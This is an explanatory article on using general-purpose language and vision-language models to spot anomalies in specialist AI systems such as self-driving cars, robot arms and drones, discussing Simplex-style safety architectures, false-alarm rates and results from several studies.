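# General-purpose AI models as overseers of specialist systems

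## What it means for a general model to oversee a specialist

A specialist is an AI system that does one narrow job very well, such as driving a car, reading a scan, moving a robot arm or playing Go. A generalist is a model trained on broad data, usually text and images from the internet. It knows something about nearly everything but does the specialist's job worse than the specialist does. Researchers have begun to use generalists to oversee specialists, in the hope that a generalist's wider knowledge will help it catch mistakes the specialist misses.

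An incident on a highway in June 2021 shows the kind of mistake in question. A Tesla Model 3 was travelling at more than 80 miles per hour on Autopilot, the company's assisted driving system, when its display began to show traffic lights streaming towards the car one after another. According to Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*, the driver later posted a second video showing that the car was behind a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights. (The AI Incident Database's *Incident 533* dates the event to 2 June.) The car's detector correctly identified the objects as traffic lights, but the system lacked the common-sense knowledge that traffic lights on the back of a truck are cargo.

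Accounts differ on what the car did next. Futurism reported that it never seemed to brake for the lights. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues later rebuilt the scene in a driving simulator. Their paper, *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), describes the original event as a disengagement, in which Autopilot hands control back to the driver.

A monitor is a component that watches a system and raises alarms. An overseer can also act on its alarms by stopping the system, correcting it or calling in a person. A false alarm from a monitor wastes someone's attention, but an overseer that acts on one can stop a car in a fast lane.

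### When checking needs less skill than doing

A specialist system can be better at its task than a general model while having much narrower knowledge. A driving system, for example, may hold its lane and judge a gap far better than a language model could, yet have no information about what trucks are for. The language model's broader knowledge doesn't by itself make it a useful checker. Anyone proposing it as an overseer still has to explain how a system that is worse at the job can find errors made by one that is better at it.

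A general model can oversee a specialist partly because some work is easier to check than to do. Writing a fast sorting program takes care, but one pass down the finished list shows whether it is in order. Similarly, the prime factors of a large number are hard to find but easy to check by multiplying them together. For other tasks, checking is harder. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of graphs, which are networks of points and lines. Anyone can draw two graphs that differ in structure, but deciding whether two arbitrary graphs do is much harder.

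For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems, written by three leading models of that year, and had human experts mark all 1,860 steps. The experts found 780 wrong. Each model then marked its own solutions, and on nearly every problem it judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right as a solver. This is encouraging but sets a low bar, because a checker that approved every step would score as well as the solver had. The weaker checkers did approve all or nearly all steps. In one proof, a model made a general claim but established it for only one input. A mid-sized open model checked the step and approved it, while the human expert marked it wrong. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a checker may need some minimum ability to solve such problems before it can find errors in their solutions.

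This failure is hard to detect because, from the outside, a monitor that approves everything looks just like a monitor watching a system that works.

A stronger solver's mistakes are also harder to catch. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models check one another's answers. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a much stronger one. Weak models contradict themselves or make arithmetic mistakes, while strong ones tend to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason from it quite consistently, so the result reads well. On the hardest problems, being better at solving barely made the models better at checking. Their accuracy in mathematics levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Today's models are far better than these, but solvers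 have improved as well as checkers, and the drop from 68% to 17% came from changing only the solver.

A specialist is almost by definition a strong solver, so these results would be bad news if a generalist needed the same expertise to check its work. The truck example suggests that it may not always need it. In the proof experiments, the solver and checker used much the same kind of knowledge, and the checker needed to be good at mathematics. But a checker doesn't need to be good at driving to know that a traffic light on a truck doesn't control traffic. A generalist should therefore help most where common knowledge is enough to expose the error, and least where only an expert would see it, as with a faint shadow on a scan or a subtly bad move.

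### The older arrangement: a simple checker for a complex controller

Engineers built safeguards around systems they could not fully trust long before language models existed. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed for control systems. Crenshaw (2008) traces its motto, "using simplicity to control complexity", to a paper Sha published in 2001.

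Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* uses sorting as its textbook example. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove a fast one correct. They wrap the fast program in a small verified layer that lets it rearrange the items in a list but never add, delete or change one. When the fast program finishes, the layer goes through the list once to check that it is in order. If the order is wrong, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The whole system is provably correct whatever the fast program does, and would still be if a human took the fast program's place.

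A steering command has no such test, because nobody can tell in the moment whether it is the correct one. Simplex uses a weaker test. It pairs a high-performance controller with a simple verified one and puts a monitor between them. Designers work out the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can always bring the system back to safety. The complex controller stays in control while the system is inside this region, and the simple controller takes over at the boundary. The Boeing 777 applies the same idea. Its sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, based on the well-understood control laws of the older 747, can handle. Safety engineers also speak of a doer and a checker, and require that the doer be unable to overrule the checker. ASTM F3269-17, a standard for drones, covers such monitors for complex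 functions, and Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies it to learned components. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that the switching rule must be designed anew for each system.

The arrangement works less well when the hard part of the task is perception rather than control. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car can't be verifiable (small enough for engineers to prove correct), tolerant (intervening only when it must) and sensitive (preventing accidents across the whole range of ordinary conditions) all at once. For example, a simple monitor that reads lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, might brake when 10% of the returning points are close by, but then it would brake for snowflakes. With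 a threshold of 90%, it would fail to brake for a motorcycle. A program that could tell snowflakes from motorcycles would solve the problem, but it may be too complicated to verify.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) describe what a verified checker can and cannot do in automated driving. They start from an earlier design in which a classical lidar program provably detects an obstacle at distance *x* if its height *y* is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This bound determines a speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the program detects only that an obstacle exists, not what it is, and its one response is a full stop, so driving is slow and cautious even when nothing has gone wrong. Certification standards keep the output of unverifiable machine learning out of the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues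 try to relax that ban slightly by proving conditions under which the layer may use a learned lane detector without weakening its guarantee.

Such a checker detects the truck as a solid object some distance ahead, but not the lights on it. A generalist monitor could recognise the lights for what they are, but it could not be verified. It reverses the Simplex arrangement in another respect, since the checker is now often much larger and harder to analyse than the system it checks. Jackson and colleagues argue that an unverified monitor offers little beyond the value of a second, different implementation, which is worth less than people often assume. They allow that such a monitor can be useful, so long as nobody treats it as sufficient.

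Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that designers should separate capability from authority. Large general models may contribute what they are good at, while a monitor derived from verified properties determines when a simple, verified controller takes over. On this view, a general model can add alarms to a conventional safety system but should not replace it.

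### What a monitor can look for

A monitor may look for out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike those the specialist was trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic sign detector built for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain, the range of conditions in which its builders claim it is safe. A rare European sign is inside that domain, but the training images may include too few examples of it. Monitors for out-of-distribution inputs usually measure how far a new image is from the training data, or how uncertain the model is about it, and neither measurement requires knowing what a traffic sign is for.

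Errors in a single component are a different target for an overseer. NDTV's *Tesla Autopilot Features Mistakes Moon For Traffic Light* (2021) includes a video of a Tesla that slowed down in July 2021 because it had taken the moon for a yellow traffic light. Business Insider collected similar cases, including a Burger King sign that a car briefly took for a stop sign. The moon is a common sight, but the detector gave it the wrong label. A second detector, or a check against a map, might have caught the error.

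In the truck case, every label was correct. Elhafsi and colleagues call this a semantic anomaly: a situation whose parts are all familiar but whose combination misleads the system. Their other example is a stop sign printed on a roadside billboard. Business Insider reported on an owner whose car repeatedly came to a full stop at the same place because of such a billboard. A monitor that measures the detector's uncertainty will not flag the problem, since even a perfectly calibrated detector could report the sign with confidence. Measuring how unusual the image is may not help either, because a road with a truck on it looks like any other road. The monitor has to reason about how the objects relate to one another and to driving, which is why a generalist is attractive for the job.

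In practice, these categories overlap. One could call the billboard a detection error, because a picture of a sign isn't a sign. Hodge and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" broadly enough to include signs that were in the training data but that the model failed to learn. The distinction still matters, because a monitor that does well on one kind of problem may be useless on another.

### Counting alarms

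Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 cases, of which 100 are real failures, and produces these results:

| | Real failure | Normal case | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| All cases | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of real failures that trigger an alarm, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that trigger one, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Even with these rates, only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, point to a real failure.

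The reason is the base rate, the share of monitored cases that are real failures, which is 1% in this example. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, the share of alarms that are genuine is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)). If failures are ten times rarer and the monitor stays the same, that share falls to about one in 56. Better specialists fail less often, so a larger share of the monitor's alarms will be false.

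A monitor's detection and false alarm rates also depend on what counts as a case. Elhafsi and colleagues count a detection if their monitor raises an alarm at any moment while the anomaly is in view, but they count false alarms moment by moment. Counting both by the trip could give quite different rates from the same recordings.

Latency is the time between an observation and the monitor's verdict on it. If a verdict takes two seconds, a car at 80 miles per hour travels about 70 metres before it arrives. A monitor checking a hospital scan can usually take longer.

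### Four questions for any overseer

The monitor may receive the raw camera images, another program's written description of them, or only the specialist's final output. If it receives only a description and that description leaves out a truck, the monitor can't use its general knowledge to work out that the truck was there.

Assessing what the overseer catches also requires detection rates for each type of problem, because a monitor with a high average rate can still miss every misread sign if it detects other problems reliably, such as an elephant on the road.

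The harm from delays and false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. A robot arm that pauses for no reason may lose a few seconds, but emergency braking on an empty highway is dangerous. Handing control to a person can also be risky, because people who have had nothing to do for an hour stop paying attention.

Finally, a monitor offers good protection only if it catches the cases the specialist misses. If each system misses one case in a hundred, but they are the same cases, the monitor adds very little. Engineers who want a backup therefore look for a different algorithm or kind of sensor, since a second copy would tend to repeat the original's faults. A generalist has learned different things from a specialist, but if both use the same camera, glare from a low sun will affect both.

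## A language model watching a simulated car and a robot arm

Elhafsi and colleagues at Stanford University and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran the first full test of this arrangement in 2023. A language model monitored a simulated car that followed hand-written driving rules and a robot arm with a learned policy, the rule by which a robot turns observations into actions. The language model could raise alarms, but nothing acted on them, so it was a monitor rather than an overseer.

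### From camera frame to verdict

The car followed a set route in CARLA, a driving simulator, and obeyed stop signs and traffic lights. The simulator supplied the positions of the ordinary signs and lights on its maps, and an object detector called YOLOv8 searched images from a single forward camera for any others. The team built 20 ordinary drives and 49 with an anomaly. In some of the 49, a billboard showed a stop sign or a truck carried a traffic light. In the rest, the car met an airplane, a boat, an elephant, a robot or a train in the next lane. These scenes made the car stop in dangerous places, such as the middle of an intersection or a freeway.

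The monitor first passes a camera frame to OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary object detector, which searches the image for whatever phrases its user supplies. The team had written a long list of objects and paired them with phrases such as "near the road" and "on the bridge". OWL-ViT's matches become a short list in plain English. For a frame showing the truck, the list might include a car on the road and a truck carrying a traffic light. The monitor inserts the list into a fixed prompt and sends it to text-davinci-003, a now-obsolete OpenAI model that accepted only text. It repeats the process with a new frame every half second.

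The prompt has the model answer four questions about each object: whether it is common to see while driving, whether it can influence the vehicle's behaviour, whether the vehicle can drive safely in its presence, and whether it can cause unpredictable or unsafe manoeuvres. The model then labels each object normal or anomalous and gives a verdict on the whole scene. This is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before its answer. The prompt also includes a worked example, in which a pedestrian's bright green balloon counts as an anomaly because the car might mistake it for a green light.

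The language model receives a description of the scene, not the image. It has no information about what the car's detector has reported or what the car is about to do, so it can judge only whether a scene like the one described might confuse a vehicle of this kind.

### Results on the road

The monitor caught 46 of the 50 anomalies (92%) and raised false alarms on 22% of the 1,585 frames without an anomaly. There were 50 anomalies in 49 drives because the team counted each period in which an anomaly was in view. The team then repeated the test with correct scene descriptions in place of OWL-ViT's.

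| Type of drive | Anomalies caught | False alarms | False alarms with correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with stop signs | none present | 9% of 309 frames | 3% |
| Ordinary, with traffic lights | none present | 46% of 494 frames | 15% |
| Stop sign on a billboard | 94% of 16 | 14% of 248 frames | 4% |
| Traffic light on a truck | 84% of 19 | 20% of 197 frames | 6% |
| Strange object | 100% of 15 | 7% of 337 frames | 0% |

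The paper reports a false-alarm rate of 37% and a true negative rate of 68% across all the ordinary drives, but the two should add up to 100%. The separate figures for stop signs and traffic lights give a false-alarm rate of about 32%, so the 37% is probably a misprint.

With correct descriptions, the language model caught all 50 anomalies, and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%. Most of the monitor's mistakes therefore came from OWL-ViT, which was trained on real photographs and performed poorly on CARLA's graphics. It often reported things "on a billboard" where there was no billboard, and in one frame it described a real stop sign as an image on a billboard. A language model relying on such a description should raise an alarm, even though the alarm will be false.

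A correct description also gives the language model part of the answer. The phrase "truck carrying a traffic light" already states the relationship that makes the scene odd, and Elhafsi and colleagues acknowledge that verdicts often depended on qualifications like this. The perfect score shows that the language model could recognise an anomaly once it was described in words, but a much less knowledgeable program had to produce the description.

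The language model itself made some of the errors. It flagged "a building by the road" because the building could block the view, though it accepted similar buildings in other frames. It interpreted "house on the sidewalk" as a house obstructing the road. In another frame, it accepted a stop sign on a billboard as normal, reasoning that an autonomous vehicle should be able to recognise and obey stop signs. When the team rearranged the objects in the descriptions of the building and the billboard, both verdicts reversed. The model's explanations also closely followed the examples in the prompt. Without examples, its answers were more inventive but less relevant and reliable.

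### Twenty-six false alarms a minute

The monitor judges two frames a second, or 120 a minute. A false-alarm rate of 22% means about 26 false alarms a minute, and the 46% rate on ordinary drives with traffic lights means about 55. With correct descriptions, there are still almost ten a minute. A car that braked for each one would hardly move, and no driver or remote operator could respond to so many.

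A high detection rate is easier to reach, since a single alarm per anomaly is enough. A monitor that ignored the camera and raised an alarm at random on 22% of frames would catch an anomaly that stays in view for *n* frames with probability 1 − 0.78ⁿ. For ten frames, or five seconds, that is 92%, the same as the language model's detection rate.

The language model probably did much better than guessing. With correct descriptions, it caught every anomaly while raising far fewer false alarms. One of the conventional detectors in the same experiment had an overall false-alarm rate of 21% and caught only 48% of the anomalies under the same counting rule. This comparison is rough, since alarms in long runs coincide with fewer anomalies than alarms scattered at random. Still, the 92% figure is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate and the time each anomaly was in view.

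### Where a conventional detector does better

The team compared the language model with two conventional detectors. SCOD estimates how uncertain a trained model is about an input. Roughly, its score is high when models that fit the training data about equally well would give different outputs for that input. The Mahalanobis detector measures how unusual an image looks. It turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together, and fits a statistical distribution to the embeddings from ordinary drives. An image far outside that distribution triggers an alarm.

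With thresholds that allowed false alarms on 5% of ordinary frames, SCOD caught 30% of the anomalies and the Mahalanobis detector caught 48%. SCOD did best on the trucks, at 63%, but this may have had little to do with the traffic lights, because the truck was a Tesla Cybertruck, which the car's perception system often failed to detect. The Mahalanobis detector did best on the strange objects, which looked rather like cartoons, and caught 67% of them. On billboard stop signs, SCOD caught 13% and the Mahalanobis detector 31%.

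The comparison makes the language model look somewhat better than it is, because it raised false alarms on about 32% of ordinary frames, over six times the rate the team allowed the other two. The model answered only "normal" or "anomaly", so the team had no threshold to adjust to make the rates equal.

The order reversed when the team looked for plain errors by the car's object detector, such as a wrong label or a box in the wrong place. On ordinary drives, SCOD caught 80% of these errors, the Mahalanobis detector 39% and the language model 9%. The team had loosened the thresholds to allow false alarms about half the time. SCOD raised them on 46% of the frames where the object detector was right, the Mahalanobis detector on 55% and the language model on 42%. Random alarms on 46% of frames would have caught about 46% of the errors, so SCOD did better than chance, while the other two did worse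 than random alarms at their own rates.

The language model's low score is unsurprising, since it was given OWL-ViT's description of the scene and not the output of the detector it was supposed to check. Elhafsi and colleagues recommend using both kinds of monitor together. This makes sense because the two caught quite different problems, but each also adds its own false alarms.

### A robot arm that fails for no clear reason

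The second specialist was CLIPort, a policy that had learned many tabletop tasks by imitation. It controlled a simulated arm and had to put blocks of one colour into bowls of another colour. In 250 trials, the team added a harmless object, such as a honey dipper. In another 250, they added a misleading object that resembled a block or a bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head beside purple blocks.

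The language model received a correct written description from the simulator instead of camera images, with a prompt to compare shapes and colours and flag anything similar "just in case". It flagged 86% of the misleading objects and 16% of the harmless ones. An autoencoder, a conventional detector that learns to reconstruct familiar images and raises an alarm when a reconstruction is poor, flagged 51% and 24% respectively. The language model often disagreed with people because of wording. For example, it judged that a light brown fedora could not pass for an orange bowl because the names of the colours are different.

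So the language model mostly agreed with human intuition about which objects would cause trouble. Its alarms still didn't predict whether the arm would fail. Adding up the paper's results for both kinds of object gives these totals:

| | Arm failed | Arm succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 130 | 125 |
| No alarm | 120 | 125 |

The arm failed in 51% of the trials with an alarm and in 49% of those without. Among the trials with a misleading object, the arm failed more often when the monitor had raised no alarm (23 of 34) than when it had raised one (113 of 216).

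A better language model would not have helped much. Even a monitor that always agreed with the human labels, flagging every misleading object and no harmless ones, would have caught only 54% of the failures and raised false alarms on 46% of the successes. The problem was the policy, which failed about 30% of the time with no extra object on the table, 46% with a harmless object and 54% with a misleading one. Adding any object therefore raised the failure rate more than making that object look like a block or a bowl. The arm sometimes mistook the spatula for a purple block, as a person might have guessed, but at other times it repeatedly reached for an empty part of the table.

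The car was an easier test because its rules made it stop whenever its detector reported a stop sign, so a misleading sign was guaranteed to cause a mistake. General knowledge helps predict what might fool a system like that, or a person, but it's a poor guide to a learned policy whose failures have no obvious connection to what is in the scene.

### Giving the model the picture

The written description was an obvious weak point, and vision-language models (VLMs) don't need one because they accept images as well as text. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Ronecker, Foutter, Elhafsi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o images from the same CARLA scenarios and asked it the same four questions. This time they scored every frame separately. GPT-4o flagged 33% of the frames with an anomaly and 3% of the frames without one. It caught 62% of the frames with strange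 objects, 30% of those with traffic lights on trucks and 12% of those with stop signs on billboards.

The false-alarm rate is much better, at about four a minute instead of 26. The detection rates aren't comparable with the original 92%, since a monitor that flags a third of the frames might still catch most anomalies at some point while they are in view. GPT-4o's explanations are more worrying. It described one billboard as a useful safety reminder about stopping. It flagged one of the trucks for being badly aligned but treated the traffic light as normal, and in another image it didn't mention the light at all. Giving the model the picture did not ensure that it identified the one relationship that mattered, though CARLA's artificial graphics may also have contributed.

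Ronecker and colleagues also tried a detector that compares the embedding of each object in view with those from ordinary drives. It caught more of the trucks than GPT-4o did (54% of frames) but had a false-alarm rate of 17%. A simpler version, which compared patches of the image, sometimes flagged the Cybertruck but ignored its cargo. It was responding to an unfamiliar vehicle and would presumably have flagged the truck even if it were empty.

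Models do better on real photographs. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025), Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues asked 32 models whether a traffic scene was anomalous, yes or no. On 100 real driving images, half of them anomalous, GPT-4o caught 60% of the anomalies and GPT-5 caught 77%. GPT-5 averaged 28.7 seconds per image. Both models are now well behind the best available, so these detection rates probably understate what a general model can do today.

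In the same work, detection depended heavily on how the model described the image. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 40% of the anomalies when it judged from its own free-form description, and 92% when it first described the street, the infrastructure, the moving objects and the environment separately. But the reported accuracy implies that its false-alarm rate also rose, from about 10% to 38%. Adding the image itself and tuning the prompts lowered false alarms to about 14%, with 90% of anomalies caught. This took five queries and nearly 18 seconds.

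Brusnicki and colleagues then trained a small open model on roughly 4,000 labelled images. It caught 91% of the anomalies in a separate test set, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%, and took 0.08 seconds per image. This is the most practical result of the group, but the trained model is closer to a specialist in known kinds of anomaly, so it loses some of the appeal of a generalist. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, and people had labelled both by correcting Gemini's answers, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model would catch kinds of anomaly that nobody has labelled yet.

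A similar problem affects *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), in which Loukas, Bassir and colleagues applied the original design, with newer language models, to 12 real scenes that had confused automated vehicles. To help OWL-ViT, they added phrases describing the anomalies in these scenes to its vocabulary, including "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights". This amounts to giving the monitor the answers in advance, which nobody could do on the road for anomalies that haven't happened yet.

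### Making the monitor fast enough to use

A monitor that takes half a minute per image is too slow to protect a moving car. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) got a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model to answer in about half a second on a single high-end graphics card. They tested it on clips made for the hazard perception part of the British driving theory test. It caught 51 of 66 hazards (77%) but raised false alarms in 84 of 180 normal cases. Compressing the model further made it slightly faster but cut detection to 11%. The same compression had not hurt performance on still images, so a developer who tested only on stills would have missed the problem.

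Runwal and colleagues set a target of at least 90% for detection and at least 80% for precision, the share of alarms that are genuine. They conclude that their system meets the precision target, at 83%. This figure comes from still images of roads, 79% of which showed damage, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every image would have scored 79%. The model raised false alarms on 38% of the undamaged roads. On video, precision was 38%, even though more than a quarter of the cases contained a hazard. It would be much lower on an ordinary drive, where hazards are rarer.

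The proposed remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row before acting. If errors were independent, a monitor with a 22% false-alarm rate would produce three false alarms in a row only about 1% of the time. But neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so a building that sets off one false alarm is likely to set off the next. Waiting also leaves the car less time to brake.

The Stanford group addressed the speed problem by putting a fast anomaly detector in front of the slow language model. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) applies this two-stage design to boats. When an alarm sounds, a vision-language model (VLM) chooses a cautious path from a small set that software has already checked for open water, or holds the boat in place until a human operator takes over. A VLM may recognise that a diver-down flag means there are people in the water,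 whereas conventional collision avoidance treats the flag as just another object.

### Judging what the car does

An odd scene is a failure only if the car handles it badly. A monitor that checks only the scene will keep raising alarms about trucks and billboards that a good driving system ignores, and more of these alarms will be pointless as the system improves.

In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) use a VLM to compare the scene with the car's behaviour in two steps. The VLM first watches a short stretch of video that ends before the crucial moment and predicts whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. It then receives a plain-language summary of what the car did and checks whether this is compatible with its prediction. On 235 artificially generated clips, this method caught 77% of the inappropriate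 actions, compared with 54% when the same model watched the whole video and answered in one step. The false-alarm rate rose from 7% to 12%.

The second step got 180 of 181 comparisons right, so nearly all the difficulty lay in working out what the scene required. In a variant with hand-marked decision times, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture of a stop sign. It caught only 19 of 40 cases in which the car failed to respond to a real but unusual hazard, such as a fire hose lying across the road. These failures are arguably more dangerous than needless reactions. The median verdict took 46.9 seconds and came after the car had acted, so for now the method is better suited to reviewing recorded drives than to live protection.

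### Telling the monitor how this system fails

The robot arm example showed that general knowledge may not reveal how a particular policy goes wrong. Past failures can reveal this, and Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) built a monitor from them in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*. A VLM watches recordings of failures and writes a likely cause for each. A language model then sorts these explanations into categories, repeats the sorting with differently worded instructions and merges the results into a single taxonomy. At run time, the monitor receives the taxonomy and recent camera images, and judges whether a failure is coming.

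They tested it on dashcam videos of crashes and near misses in human-driven cars, and on a simulated robot navigating an office. The table gives F1 scores, which combine detection rate and precision. A monitor must do well on both to score highly, and a perfect score is 100. "Familiar" data resembles the recordings behind the taxonomy, while "new" data comes from a different video collection or building. The trained classifiers are conventional models that learned from labelled failures.

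| Monitor | Driving, familiar | Driving, new | Warning time | Office, familiar | Office, new | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With taxonomy | 71 | 78 | 0.61 s | 77 | 50 | 1.21 s |
| Without taxonomy | 54 | 70 | 0.47 s | 67 | 41 | 0.76 s |
| Method of Elhafsi and colleagues | 12 | 50 | 0.17 s | 40 | 27 | 1.38 s |
| Trained classifier | 65 | 25 | 0.51 s | 79 | 22 | 1.01 s |

The taxonomy improved the score in all four tests, by 8 to 17 points. The trained classifiers were competitive with the general models on familiar data, but their performance dropped sharply on new data, where the general models did better. This is some of the clearest evidence that broad knowledge helps a monitor when conditions change.

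The older method's poor scores are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because it looks for strange scenes and most crashes don't involve one. In a typical rear-end collision, every vehicle is ordinary and one of them is too close. The warning times are a problem for every monitor in the table. At 80 miles per hour, a car travels about 22 metres in 0.61 seconds, and the commercial models that Brusnicki and colleagues timed took at least 2.6 seconds to answer.

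The office robot had more time, and its failures followed more of a pattern. It tended to collide with glass doors, blank walls and thin objects that stuck out. In one demonstration, the policy mistook a glass door for open space. The monitor matched the scene to a known type of failure and handed control to a simpler geometric planner, which avoided the collision. This is the Simplex arrangement from conventional engineering, except that a general model with no guarantees decides when to switch.

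The list is only as accurate as the VLM's explanations of failures. On a separate set of robot-arm failures with known causes, another language model judged that the VLM's explanation agreed with the experts' in 76% of simulated cases and 57% of real ones. Gupta and colleagues used the list to choose where to collect more training data for the office robot, which cut its failure rate from 46% to 18%. Collecting the same amount of data evenly cut it to 34%. A robot retrained on data chosen with the list will fail in different places, so its monitor will need a new list.

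## A drone with a fast anomaly detector and a slow language model

Elhafsi and colleagues had a language model judge a new scene every half second, which produced about 26 false alarms a minute. A year later, much the same Stanford group published *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024). Their design, AESOP, calls on the language model only when something unfamiliar appears, and keeps the vehicle safe while it waits for the answer.

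The main example for AESOP is a delivery drone. A small, fast model compares each scene with the drone's past flights and raises an alarm if it finds nothing similar. A large language model then judges whether the unfamiliar thing is dangerous. While the language model runs, a planner limits the drone to movements that keep several escape routes open. The language model's output can send the drone to a different landing site, so AESOP oversees the drone as well as monitoring it.

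### Comparing the scene with past flights

The fast detector needs a store of observations from successful flights. An object detector lists what is in view, and a template turns the list into a short text that also states what the aircraft is and what it is doing. The text must include the aircraft's task because ice on a helipad matters when the aircraft is about to land there but hardly matters when it is passing overhead. An embedding model then converts each text into a vector.

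In flight, the system does the same with the current scene and compares the new vector, *e*, with each stored vector, *eᵢ*. It uses the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and falls as they diverge. The simplest anomaly score is the highest similarity with its sign reversed:

*s*(*e*) = −maxᵢ (*eᵢ* · *e*) / (‖*eᵢ*‖ ‖*e*‖)

A scene that matches a stored one exactly scores −1, and less familiar scenes score higher. Most of the published tests use the five closest stored scenes instead of only the closest.

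To set the alarm threshold, the system scores each stored scene against all the others and takes the 95th percentile of those scores. This method needs no examples of anomalies, which are rare and hard to collect, but it raises false alarms on about 5% of scenes like the stored ones.

The team tested the detector on written scenes for a warehouse robot, a driverless taxi and an air taxi. The air taxi was the hardest case because its anomalies resembled ordinary sights. For example, a swarming flock counted as an anomaly, but a flying bird did not. With 80% of the ordinary scenes in the store, MPNet, an embedding model with 110 million parameters, classified 93% of the air taxi scenes correctly. GPT-4 got 75% right when it answered directly and 86% with chain-of-thought prompting. MPNet outperformed GPT-4 only once the store covered enough of the ordinary objects and combinations. Its accuracy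 also depended on the threshold, and at the 75th percentile it was 83%, below GPT-4's best.

Sinha and colleagues define an anomaly as a departure from what the robot has already handled. MPNet could compare new scenes with a record of that experience, but GPT-4 had no such record and had to guess what was normal for this drone. The result therefore doesn't mean that MPNet understood the scenes better.

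The written scenes also contained at most three objects. On the more crowded driving scenes from the 2023 experiment, MPNet caught only 69% of the anomalies at a 5% false-alarm rate, even with correct descriptions. Mistral, an embedding model about 64 times larger, caught 95% at the same false-alarm rate, but took 0.32 seconds per scene on the drone's computer, compared with 0.028 for MPNet. When the descriptions came directly from the object detector, errors included, Mistral's accuracy was about 70%.

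New places also cause false alarms. When the team removed from the store every route on which an anomaly later appeared, so that the car was driving on unfamiliar roads, Mistral's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 19%. The rate for a detector that embedded the camera image itself rose from 5% to 57%, because a new street looks different even when it contains no anomaly.

### How often a 5% threshold fires

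The object detector and MPNet together take about 0.05 seconds, so the drone can check its surroundings nearly 20 times a second. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the drone would average about one false alarm a second. The chance of at least one in any second would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

But successive checks, like the car's neighbouring camera frames, are not independent. At 2.5 metres per second, the drone moves only 12.5 centimetres between checks, so false alarms come in long runs. If a typical run lasted three seconds, the 60 false alarms in a minute would amount to a single interruption.

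Results from robot arms support this. In *Rewind-IL*, Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that checks an arm 30 times a second and counts the run as a failure if any check crosses the threshold. With a 5% threshold, its balanced accuracy (the average of its detection rate and the share of successful runs it left alone) was 51%, about the same as guessing. With a 0.1% threshold, it was 95%. If the checks were independent, even the 0.1% threshold would set off a false alarm in 59% of 30-second runs, but in the tests only about 2% of successful runs had one.

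An engineer therefore can't work out the number of interruptions from the 5% alone, and has to count them on recorded flights. AESOP can also interrupt itself repeatedly over the same object, because the fast detector starts checking again as soon as the language model dismisses an anomaly, and the object may still be in view. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the detector could learn from the dismissed cases, but did not build this.

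### Judging whether the anomaly matters

The second stage puts the scene into a prompt and has a language model decide whether the aircraft can continue or should use one of its fallback plans. The team tested this on unusual air taxi scenes. Some were dangerous, and others were harmless, such as a plane on a known flight path.

| Language model | Dangerous anomalies caught | False alarms on harmless anomalies |
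|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with chain of thought | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 6% |
| GPT-4 with chain of thought | 89% | 10% |

All of these models are long out of date, but the pattern is still informative. A small model was enough to find the anomalies, while Llama 2 was little better than guessing at judging the danger. The store of past flights can show that a burning rooftop is new to this aircraft, but the information about fire comes from the general model, which has no record of where this aircraft has flown.

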